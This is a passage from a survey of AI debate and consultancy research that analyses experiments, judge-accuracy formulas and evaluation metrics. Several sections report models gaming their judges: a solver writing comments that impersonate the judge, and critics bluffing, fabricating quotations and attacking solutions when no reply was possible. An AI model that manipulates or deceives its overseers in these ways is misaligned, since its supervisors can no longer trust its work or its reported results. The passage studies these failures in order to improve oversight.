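None of these studies produced a model that answers questions better. Kenton and colleagues tested for that in August 2026 with the mathematics experiments described earlier. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both a solver called Alice and a critic called Bob, and learns from both roles. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solves about 67% of the problems on its own. Alice's accuracy starts slightly below the judge's and soon passes it.

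The judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers use the answer key only to measure progress, and they test on problems held back from training. Kenton and colleagues explain in their summary that a developer would keep only Alice's first response after training.

Without Bob, Alice's answer accuracy peaked at 72.6% before it fell. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with the true labels. Alice had learned to write comments posing as the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

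With Bob, answer accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed at its higher peak, which matters more than the increase itself. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

The two-point difference in peaks is based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch training Alice to solve problems, so slower training could explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

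In these experiments, the win rate can stay stable while Alice and Bob are both learning, if they improve at the same pace. To check for this, the researchers made each player face slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice kept getting better at winning for about the first 40% of training, and her answer accuracy levelled off at roughly the same point. Bob stopped improving after about 25%.

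### What the critic learns

Bob got better at winning partly by pointing out steps that Alice had really skipped, and partly by quibbling about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. At first he often conceded when Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. This happened whether or not his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, because the reward for beating Alice outweighed the instructions.

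The good result also depended on capping Bob's critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. Without the cap, Bob exploited the judge and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally lead to this unless developers restrict the players. The cap has a drawback, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking Alice's solution or defending it. He improved slowly. When they rewarded him only for labelling solutions as correct or incorrect, he learned to do it well. So Bob could identify correct solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

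Some of the evidence on incentives is more encouraging. In one test the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training she sometimes revealed the instruction, writing things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By late in training she ignored it and solved the problems, because correct solutions were the easier way to win. This also happened without a critic, but in that case the judge became easier to fool again as training went on. An instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment, and a model with a lasting aim of its own might be harder to change.

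They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing and made up quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a chance to reply recovered much of the loss, and answer accuracy almost matched that of the two-turn debate with the normal judge. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge.

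Competition without argument did not help. In a preliminary experiment, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it judged better. It became easier to fool even faster than when it saw one solution at a time. This is a little surprising because double consultancy, which also gives the judge two cases to compare, was successful. But double consultancy was used only to judge consultants that had already finished training. In this experiment, the comparison determined Alice's reward during training, so she could learn whatever made one solution look better than another.

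### Does the critic have to be trained?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper way to study these effects, sampling many answers from a model instead of training one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker open model judged the results. Picking the solution the judge rates highest from a larger sample imitates stronger training on the judge's ratings. The method costs about $500 per question, so the main experiment had only 28 questions, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

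On the ten programming questions, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge favoured, without a critic, raised the solver's win rate but lowered answer accuracy. With a critic, the solver won less often, but its winning solutions were more often correct. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further. On the visual puzzles, selecting the solutions the judge favoured raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On the proofs, adding a critic helped, but letting the solver reply raised its win rate and lowered accuracy. Giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate on the proofs, but not on the other two tasks.

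Strengthening the critic, by using the critique that hurt a solution most out of several, made almost no difference on average. A follow-up analysis suggests that having several critiques does help, mainly because averaging over them gives a steadier score, and much less because the critic picks its strongest attack.

On one of the programming questions, a critique containing a wrong figure persuaded the judge to reject a program that was indeed incorrect. The program used a wrong formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a branching network. In the weaker of two critiques, the critic checked several small cases, decided that the formula matched all of them, and insisted that it must be wrong anyway. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In the stronger critique, the critic took a centre point joined to two others and said that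 the right answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, which brought the judge's estimate down to 0%. The researchers describe this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5, because the first move from the centre always reaches an outer point and getting from there to the other takes four moves on average. The formula's answer of 6 is still wrong, so the judge was right to reject the program.

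Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and they consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions the model already writes, one question at a time, whereas training can find a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, which fits this explanation. Arcadia Alignment's researchers list such tricks among the things their method could miss, and say they can't tell from their data whether strengthening the critic is useful.

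### Worse verdicts, better answers

A 2026 reinforcement-learning study shows how far judge accuracy can diverge from answer accuracy. Two copies of an open Qwen model debated solutions to competition mathematics problems before a much smaller Llama judge. In the longer version, one copy proposed a solution, the other criticised it, the first replied, and the critic responded last. Answer accuracy rose during training. With the weak judge, debate training led to higher final answer accuracy than training the solver on the judge's approval alone, but lower than training it on the answer key.

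The judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then condemn it in harsh, emotional language in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can still learn from a judge whose accuracy has fallen. Suppose that 80% of solutions are correct, and that the judge at first approves 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. The judge is right 82% of the time. If a harsh critic then lowers those approval rates to 30% and 5%, the judge is right only 43% of the time. But correct solutions are still more likely to be approved than incorrect ones, so training still favors correct solutions. A researcher who reported only the judge's accuracy would conclude that training had failed.

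The training curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of these problems, and think this led the researchers to handicap it by limiting how much it could write. Answer accuracy may therefore have risen partly because the model was recovering from that limit. Repeating the experiment on harder problems and letting the solver have the last word would be useful.

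### A payoff that would reveal whether training worked

In all these protocols, a developer who sees only the win rate can't tell whether accuracy is rising or falling. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol designed to remove this problem, at least in theory. A prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is badly wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim. This is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error in an argument so complicated that the opponent can't find it.

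Their theorems apply if training reaches an equilibrium of this game. If the prover makes only claims it knows how to settle, and its conclusion doesn't depend on a small set of fragile evidence, it gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error allowance. An allowance of 1% therefore guarantees a probability of at least 95%. If the prover can't break its argument down in this way, its expected payoff falls below a known threshold, so a developer could use the payoff to check whether training had succeeded, without needing an answer key.

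Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models in this way on QuALITY questions. Both players were copies of a very small Llama model, with one billion parameters, and stronger commercial models checked the final claims. The estimator was trained to match its probabilities to those checks, and the prover was trained on its reward. Over 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear trend. The prover hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train.

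Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have the right incentives and still be impossible for language models to learn through ordinary training, and they argue that the cause is structural rather than a matter of model size. Their evidence for a structural cause is thin. In a transcript they print, the prover's smaller claims have little to do with the answer they should support, and the estimator gives nearly all of them a probability close to 50% even though it can read the story. Models that can't yet break down an argument or check a claim against a text aren't really playing the game that the theorems describe. Because the prover never got better at winning, the experiment leaves open whether a prover that did improve would also have been right more often.

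## Consultancy results depend on how often the consultant is honest

In a debate with assigned roles, one debater always defends the correct answer. A consultant defends only one answer, which may be wrong, so researchers running a consultancy experiment have to choose how often that happens. Most choose half the time. A different choice can change the reported accuracy by more than 20 points, even if the judge behaves the same way.

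Let q be the share of sessions in which the consultant defends the correct answer. The judge is right in those sessions when the consultant wins (at rate h), and in the others when it loses (at rate 1 − d), so

judge accuracy = q·h + (1 − q)(1 − d)

With q = 1/2, this is the earlier formula for J.

*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small study with 40 trials per condition, supplies real numbers to try it on. The judge was right in 97.5% of trials when the consultant defended the correct answer and in 32.5% when the consultant defended the wrong one. With debate, the judge was right 82.5% of the time. (The study lists 57.5% as its average for consultancy, but its own counts, 39 and 13 correct verdicts out of 40 each, average to 65%.)

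- At q = 0.5, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.975 + 0.5 × 0.325 = 65%.
- At q = 0.9, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.325 = 91%.

So consultancy loses to debate by 17.5 points when half the consultants are honest, and wins by 8.5 points when nine in ten are.

The 91% is weak evidence of the judge's skill, though. Someone who believed every consultant would score 50% when the consultant is honest half the time and 90% when it is honest nine times in ten. The judge beats that baseline by 15 points in the first case and by only 1 point in the second.

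These calculations hold h and d fixed while q changes. A judge who knew that nine consultants in ten were honest would probably become more trusting, which would raise both h and d. The formula applies to a judge who doesn't know the mix or doesn't adjust to it.

Raising q by one point changes accuracy by h + d − 1 points, so making consultants honest more often helps only if the judge does better with honest consultants than with dishonest ones. The judge did not do better with honest consultants in one of the first consultancy experiments.

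### Skilled and unskilled liars

Michael and colleagues found that judges were 74% accurate with human consultants and 80% accurate with GPT-4 consultants, but the patterns of error were very different. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. With GPT-4, judges were less accurate when the consultant defended the correct answer, at 74%, than when it defended the wrong one.

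| Consultant | Judge right when consultant is honest (h) | Judge right when consultant is dishonest (1 − d) | Accuracy at q = 0.5 | Accuracy at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% |

The 88% follows from the other two human figures if exactly half the consultants were honest. The last column is calculated with the formula.

Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, had strong evidence that it was on the wrong side. An honest GPT-4 gave no such evidence, so the judge stayed suspicious. GPT-4 also argued poorly in general. It quoted 169 characters of new text per round, against 402 for human consultants, and 26% of the text it quoted repeated its earlier quotations. With only 76 GPT-4 sessions, about 38 for each side,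 the 13-point gap between honest and dishonest sessions could be due to chance. The gap for human consultants is larger and in the expected direction.

One of the study's main conclusions depends on the even split between honest and dishonest consultants. From GPT-4 to skilled humans, judge accuracy rose in debate (78% to 84%) and fell in consultancy (80% to 74%). Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that debate improves as speakers become more capable while consultancy deteriorates. But the human consultants were better than GPT-4 at both lying and defending the truth. When consultants are equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the humans' advantage at lying affects accuracy more than their advantage at defending the truth. Based on the same figures, judges would be more accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 if more than about 66% of consultants were honest.

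Debate's ten-point lead over human consultancy has a similar break-even point. Solving 0.88q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.84 gives q ≈ 0.86, so human consultancy would match human debate if about six in seven consultants were honest. This figure is rough because there were only about 48 consultancies for each side. If the true accuracy with honest consultants (h) were 84% instead of 88%, consultancy could not overtake debate at any q.

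### Even odds and judges who already know something

The judges of the science-fiction stories started with no idea of the answer. But when judges start with some knowledge, a consultant who is right half the time moves their accuracy towards 50%, wherever it began. This is because each time they give up their own view and follow the consultant, they accept an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

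*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on factual claims about COVID-19. To make the comparison with debate fair, the consultant argued for an answer chosen at random, which had a 50% chance of being correct. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final ten-point gap was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Part of the gap may come from debate helping judges, and part from the consultants being right less often (50%) than the judges were before consultancy (61.4%).

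Model judges show the drift toward 50% more clearly. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, about as much as it fell after debate. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% when the researchers had implanted a true general belief about the topic, and raised it from 11% to 21% when they had implanted a false one. Debate moved accuracy in each group slightly further from 50%.

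If the consultants in that experiment defended each answer equally often, judges could produce this pattern just by deferring to them occasionally. A judge who starts at 92% accuracy and follows the consultant in 40% of sessions would score 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 50% = 75%. If the consultants were honest nine times in ten, the same judge would score 91%, and consultancy would seem to do almost no harm.

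### Roger's case for letting the consultant choose

Making the consultant honest in half the sessions suits a worst-case test, because a capable speaker is trying to deceive in the other half. Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (March 2024) that this is a poor model of how anyone would use an untrusted AI, and that researchers should compare debate with a stronger baseline.

In Roger's proposal, the consultant picks an answer and justifies it, and a non-expert estimates the probability that the answer is correct. That probability is the consultant's reward, and training continues until the consultant is as convincing as it can be. After training, the consultant's choice is the final answer, with no judge involved, so the procedure's accuracy is whatever value of q the training produces.

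Roger argues that training raises q even if the AI is inclined to mislead people, as long as true answers are easier to argue for. Suppose a judge gives the best case for the correct answer 60% on average and the best case for the incorrect one 55%. A consultant trained to maximise its reward will choose the correct answer every time, because 60 is more than 55. In ordinary consultancy, the same five-point difference gives the judge only a weak signal.

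Under some conditions, open consultancy could even beat debate. If the averages stay at 60% and 55% but the judge's reactions vary widely and unpredictably between arguments, a single debate depends mostly on which argument happens to persuade the judge more, and the judge is right only slightly more than half the time. The consultant can't predict this variation, so it still does best by choosing the answer with the higher average. Roger also points to questions that need a long calculation. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result, while a debater with an assigned answer takes a risk by starting an honest calculation, because it may support the opponent.

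Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories, assuming the consultant had been trained by reinforcement learning. Roger's estimate for a set of very hard science questions was 50%.

Two of the researchers whose baseline the proposal criticised replied to it. Julian Michael wrote in the comments on *Open consultancy* that even odds were chosen for measurement, not as advice on how to use an AI. If a model is right 90% of the time, a supervisor can score 90% by deferring to it without checking its answers, and any difference between two methods of supervision has to show up in the remaining 10%. Starting from 50% makes a difference easier to detect, as the 15-point and one-point gaps in the replication study illustrate. Michael added that debaters could choose their answers too, so open consultancy should be compared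 with open debate.

Akbir Khan objected that, in consultancy, there is no reason to assume true answers are easier to defend before a non-expert judge. Khan could write one plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge would see both and have to choose. If the false argument is more convincing, training leads an open consultant to argue for the wrong answer every time, whereas a consultant with a randomly assigned answer argues for the right one in half of the sessions.

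Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to get debate to work, and that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable AIs. Roger thought judges should stop consulting the AI on questions where they can't tell good arguments from bad. That is sound advice if judges can recognise those questions, but recognising them is difficult.

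Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of an experiment is clear. A researcher who wants to know how much a judge can learn from a speaker who may be lying needs plenty of lies, and can get them by having the consultant lie half the time. Someone deciding whether to build a debate system or just ask a model needs to know how the two compare.

### What happened when speakers chose

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open and assigned roles without training a model or running new sessions. They had already run every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so they asked the consultant model each question directly and kept the session in which it defended the answer it gave. Similarly, in each debate they marked the debater assigned the model's own answer as the protagonist.

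For the open-role results, q is the share of those answers that were correct. It ranged from 71% to 88%, depending on the type of task.

Consultants won at least as often as protagonists on every type of task, which makes sense because a consultant has no opponent. Judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the speaker had chosen the correct answer, but much worse when it had chosen the wrong one, because they believed the consultant about equally often in both cases. In open debate, the opponent gave them a better chance of noticing the error.

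How much this trade is worth depends on q. Debate loses some accuracy on the share q of questions where the speaker is right and gains some on the share 1 − q where it is wrong. To break even, each point lost on the first group has to buy q/(1 − q) points on the second:

| Task | Speaker's choice correct (q) | Points debate must gain when the speaker is wrong, per point lost when it is right |
|---|---|---|
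| Text hidden from the judge | 88% | 7.3 |
| Text only, nothing hidden | 84% | 5.3 |
| Questions with images | 71% | 2.4 |

On tasks with hidden texts, where the threshold is highest, debate fell short of it, and open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy. On the other two types of task, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as with open consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

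Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure here. Kenton and colleagues argue that a judge used in training most needs to notice when the stronger model is mistaken. A judge who approves whatever the model believes will reinforce its errors along with its knowledge. By that standard, open debate did better, even where its overall accuracy was lower.

The formula would overestimate the accuracy of open consultancy if h and d came from an assigned-role experiment and q were set to 0.84. Judges were about as accurate with honest consultants in both setups, but they caught fewer errors when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenter had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. Assigned errors also fall on easy questions, where a lie is easier to spot.

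Elasky and colleagues use a more natural open design in their 2026 experiments, where the consultant writes its own solution to a problem instead of arguing for one of two prepared answers. Here q is the share of solutions that are correct. They also run a version of consultancy in which the judge sees only the solution, not the consultant's later speeches. Comparing the two versions shows how much the consultant's advocacy helps or hurts the judge, beyond what the judge learns from the solution alone.

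### The honesty of present models

All open-role results obtained by prompting face a serious objection. The speakers in the 2024 experiments defended the answer they would have given to a direct question. Their developers had trained them to answer such questions truthfully, so q measured how often these particular models were right when they were trying to be. It doesn't show how often a model would defend the correct answer after training that rewarded it for convincing the judge, or if it had some reason to mislead.

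Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges are right 95% of the time when an open consultant is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, and that the figures for open debate are 88% and 45%. If today's model chooses the correct answer 84% of the time (q = 0.84), both procedures give an accuracy of about 81%, so an experiment would show almost no difference between them. If a later model chose the correct answer only half the time, accuracy would fall to 52.5% with consultancy and 66.5% with debate.

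Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that results from open consultancy are heavily biased by how current models behave, and that future systems may behave differently. They also object to assigning the consultant's side at random. If debate beats consultancy under random assignment, they say, this only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise call consultancy with random assignment a weak baseline.

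A partial remedy is to run both sides of every question and record which one the model would have picked. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), for instance, each consultant chose a position on a contested question and argued for it, then argued the opposite position in a second session. That study had no answer key, but with one, the same design would give separate values of h and d for chosen and assigned positions, and readers could use whatever value of q they thought realistic.

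### Scoring the incentive instead

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that is meant to do without q. They treat the judge's probability as a score that the AI, or *agent*, is trying to maximise, and ask how much more it would earn by arguing for the truth. Let t be the probability the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it. Let f be the probability the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that. The *agent score difference* is

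ASD = log t − log f

Their example has t = 0.8 and f = 0.6, which gives log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate sessions. A positive result means the agent earns a higher reward for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, and zero means it has no reason to prefer either.

The score difference is correctly 0 for OpenTrust, the hypothetical protocol whose judge always believes the AI and so provides no supervision. Both t and f are 1, which gives log 1 − log 1 = 0.

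They tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini was the only judge. There were five agents: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers compared four kinds of protocol:

- A blind judge answers alone, and the agent's score depends on whether it happens to agree.
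- In "Propaganda", the judge reads one argument for one answer. The researchers intend this as a simple model of RLHF.
- In consultancy, the judge can also question the agent. They tested four versions, varying the number of turns and who spoke first.
- In debate, two agents argue for opposite answers. They again tested four versions, varying the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke simultaneously.

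The results use a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2 and is based on the Brier score, a squared-error score for probabilities.

| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier version) | Equivalent mean probability on the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 1.235 | 81% |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 84% to 86% |

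The last column is a conversion explained below. Debate scored highest, but only three to five percentage points above a judge working alone. The test used 100 problems, most of which the judge could solve without help.

Consultancy did far worse than Propaganda, in which the judge reads a single argument and asks nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction lets the agent manipulate the judge. They may be right, but the prompts also differed. Agents in debate and Propaganda shared a prompt and were told that an opponent would argue the other side. Consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the prompt.

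The researchers also asked whether truth pays better as agents become more persuasive. For this they needed an agent's average score over both answers, which requires a value of q after all. They derived it from the incentive itself:

q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

The parameter β sets how strongly the agent responds to the incentive. In the example with an ASD of 0.29, β = 1 gives q = 0.57, while β = 0.1 gives q = 0.95. As β approaches zero, the agent always picks whichever answer earns more. Treating q as a response to incentives is better than treating it as a fixed trait of a model, though β is no easier to know in advance than q. The association between persuasiveness and ASD was positive in all four versions of debate and inconsistent in consultancy, but both results are weak evidence because they come from only five agents.

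The measure still depends on how well present models lie. Researchers tell an instruction-following model to argue for a falsehood and record how far the judge believes it. If the model lies clumsily, f is low and the protocol looks good. The consultancies of Michael and colleagues show how large this effect could be. With the judges' verdicts in place of probabilities, the gap between h and d was about 0.48 for human consultants and 0.61 for GPT-4. By this standard, GPT-4's consultancies rewarded the truth more strongly, mainly because GPT-4 was worse at lying.

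### Is judge accuracy the wrong metric?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to evaluate a protocol. They accept that it is equivalent to their own measure for simultaneous debate between identical debaters, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we treat as the agent. But they say the two measures aren't equivalent for consultancy, so the comparisons with consultancy in earlier debate experiments are incorrect.

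The Brier version of their own measure doesn't support the second claim. A footnote in the paper defines it as

ASD = −|(t, f) − (1, 0)|² + |(t, f) − (0, 1)|²

The expansion that follows is worked out here and does not appear in the paper. Writing out the squares gives

ASD = −(t − 1)² − f² + t² + (f − 1)² = 2t − 2f = 2(t − f)

The squared terms cancel, leaving twice the difference between the judge's two probabilities. For t = 0.8 and f = 0.6, the original and simplified expressions both equal 0.4.

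Now take a consultant who defends each answer equally often. When it argues for the truth, the judge's probability on the true answer is t. When it argues for the falsehood, that probability is 1 − f. The mean, M, is

M = (t + 1 − f)/2 = 1/2 + (t − f)/2

so ASD = 4M − 2. The Brier version is the judge's average probability on the true answer at q = 1/2, stretched onto a different scale. Any two protocols will come out in the same order on both. The formula also has the same shape as J = 1/2 + (h − d)/2, with probabilities in place of verdicts.

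The footnote puts two probabilities from separate sessions into a single pair. If the software instead gave each session its own Brier score and then subtracted, the result would be 2(t − f)(2 − t − f). That equals 2(t − f) whenever t and f add up to 1, as they do for a blind judge and in simultaneous debate between identical debaters, but generally not in consultancy. The conversions to 81% for the blind judge and 85% to 86% for simultaneous debate hold either way. The figures for consultancy and Propaganda, and strictly speaking those for sequential debate, assume the software used the formula as printed.

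The criticism of judge accuracy is right about open roles but mostly wrong about assigned ones. OpenTrust scores above 90% only because the model choosing the answers is truthful. If the experimenter assigned correct and incorrect answers equally often, a judge who always believed the AI would score 50%, and accuracy would reveal the protocol's weakness as well as the new measure does. Earlier researchers who compared debate with evenly assigned consultancy were already measuring something very close to the incentive to tell the truth. Accuracy still differs from M because it counts only which answer the judge favours, while M also counts by how much.

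The log version does add information, because it depends on the ratio of t to f. A trusting judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.6 and a sceptical judge with t = 0.3 and f = 0.1 both have a mean probability of 60% on the true answer and a Brier ASD of 0.4. The log ASD is 0.29 for the trusting judge and 1.10 for the sceptical one. An agent whose reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability would therefore gain almost four times as much from telling the truth to the sceptical judge as to the trusting one.

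Which version to use therefore depends on how the developer plans to reward the agent. Michael and colleagues scored their debaters by the logarithm of the judge's probability, and with a reward like that, the log version measures the agent's incentive. In the 2026 training experiments with Alice and Bob, the solver's basic reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, so the plain difference measured its incentive. If the judge ever gives a false answer a probability of zero, the log version becomes infinite for that question and makes the average infinite too, which is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend the Brier version in practice.

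Both versions, like accuracy, are averages over questions, and a good average can hide questions on which lying scores better than honesty. Suppose t − f is 0.5 on 90 questions and −0.5 on the other ten. The mean difference is 0.4, and the judge's average probability on the truth is 70%, but an agent that could recognise the ten questions would still learn to lie on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst score differences as well as the mean, particularly where a single undetected falsehood, such as a vulnerability slipped into code, could do serious damage.

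## Measures for judges who agree too readily

When speakers choose their own answers, a setup called open roles, most answers may be correct, and a judge can score well just by always agreeing with the speaker. Researchers who use this setup therefore need measures that count correct and incorrect answers separately.

### Five measures from one table

A judge who accepts or rejects a proposal can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

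| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is correct | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), or false rejection |
| Proposal is incorrect | False positive (FP), or false acceptance | True negative (TN) |

Each row gives one of the speaker's two win rates, h = TP/(TP + FN) and d = FP/(FP + TN). The share of correct proposals across all N sessions is q = (TP + FN)/N.

| Measure | Formula | Score of a judge who accepts everything |
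|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/N | q |
| Balanced accuracy | (h + 1 − d)/2 | 1/2 |
| Youden's J | h + (1 − d) − 1 = h − d | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | ½ × [2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN)] | q/(1 + q) |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0/0, usually set to 0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proposals that the judge accepts and the share of incorrect ones that the judge rejects. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is the sum of those shares minus one, which equals h − d. (The J in the earlier formulas, which stood for judge accuracy and assumed even odds, is balanced accuracy, not Youden's J.) Balanced accuracy equals 1/2 plus half of Youden's J, so the two always rank judges in the same order.

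Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for correct proposals and one for incorrect ones. An F1 score is high only if the judge identifies most of the proposals in a class and is usually right when it assigns a proposal to that class. The Matthews coefficient is the Pearson correlation between verdict and truth, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

When half the proposals are correct (q = ½), the earlier formula for accuracy, q·h + (1 − q)(1 − d), becomes (h + 1 − d)/2, which is balanced accuracy. For other values of q, accuracy minus balanced accuracy is (q − ½)(h + d − 1), so accuracy is higher when most proposals are correct and the judge leans towards accepting.

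### A consultant who raised accuracy without informing the judge

Experiments by Elasky and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed solutions to 119 visual puzzles and got 72 right, and the older Opus 4.5 judged them. The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy), or a debate with a critic who could agree or disagree. The counts below are calculated from the published error percentages.

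| | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 72) | 47 | 69 | 71 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted (of 47) | 19 | 33 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.4% | 62.8% | 75.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Youden's J | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The consultant's defence raised the judge's accuracy by almost seven points, but Youden's J hardly changed because the judge accepted more solutions, both right and wrong. False rejections fell from 25 to 3 while false acceptances rose from 19 to 33, and accuracy went up only because most of the solutions were right. If 47 had been right and 72 wrong, the same acceptance rates would have lowered accuracy from 62% to 56%. Debate improved all five measures, mainly because the judge accepted 11 fewer wrong solutions than in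 consultancy.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about these experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used the same pairing to explain why they avoid accuracy. They wrote that the consultancy judge always agreed with the consultant, which would give 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. In fact, the judge rejected 17 of the 119 solutions, 14 of them rightly, and its published macro-F1 was 0.615. Their arithmetic is right for a judge who always agrees. If 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts every solution, the F1 score is 2 × 0.608/1.608 = 0.756 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, which gives an average of 0.378.

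### The size of debate's advantage

The post added mathematics problems to the code and logic tasks and reported debate's gain over consultancy on several measures. The macro-F1 gains for mathematics below come from subtracting the posted scores. All gains are in percentage points, and the gain in Youden's J is always twice the gain in balanced accuracy.

| Task | Debater / judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
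|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +14.3 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 | +15.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | +6.3 | +15.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | +5.8 | +6.4 |
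| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +3.4 |

The same five pairings show a statistically significant gain in both accuracy and balanced accuracy, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. For the larger Qwen models on code, debate left h almost unchanged at about 95% and lowered d from roughly 61% to 33%. Balanced accuracy gives that 28-point improvement a weight of one half, while accuracy gives it a weight of 26%, the share of solutions that were wrong, so the gain in accuracy is about half as large.

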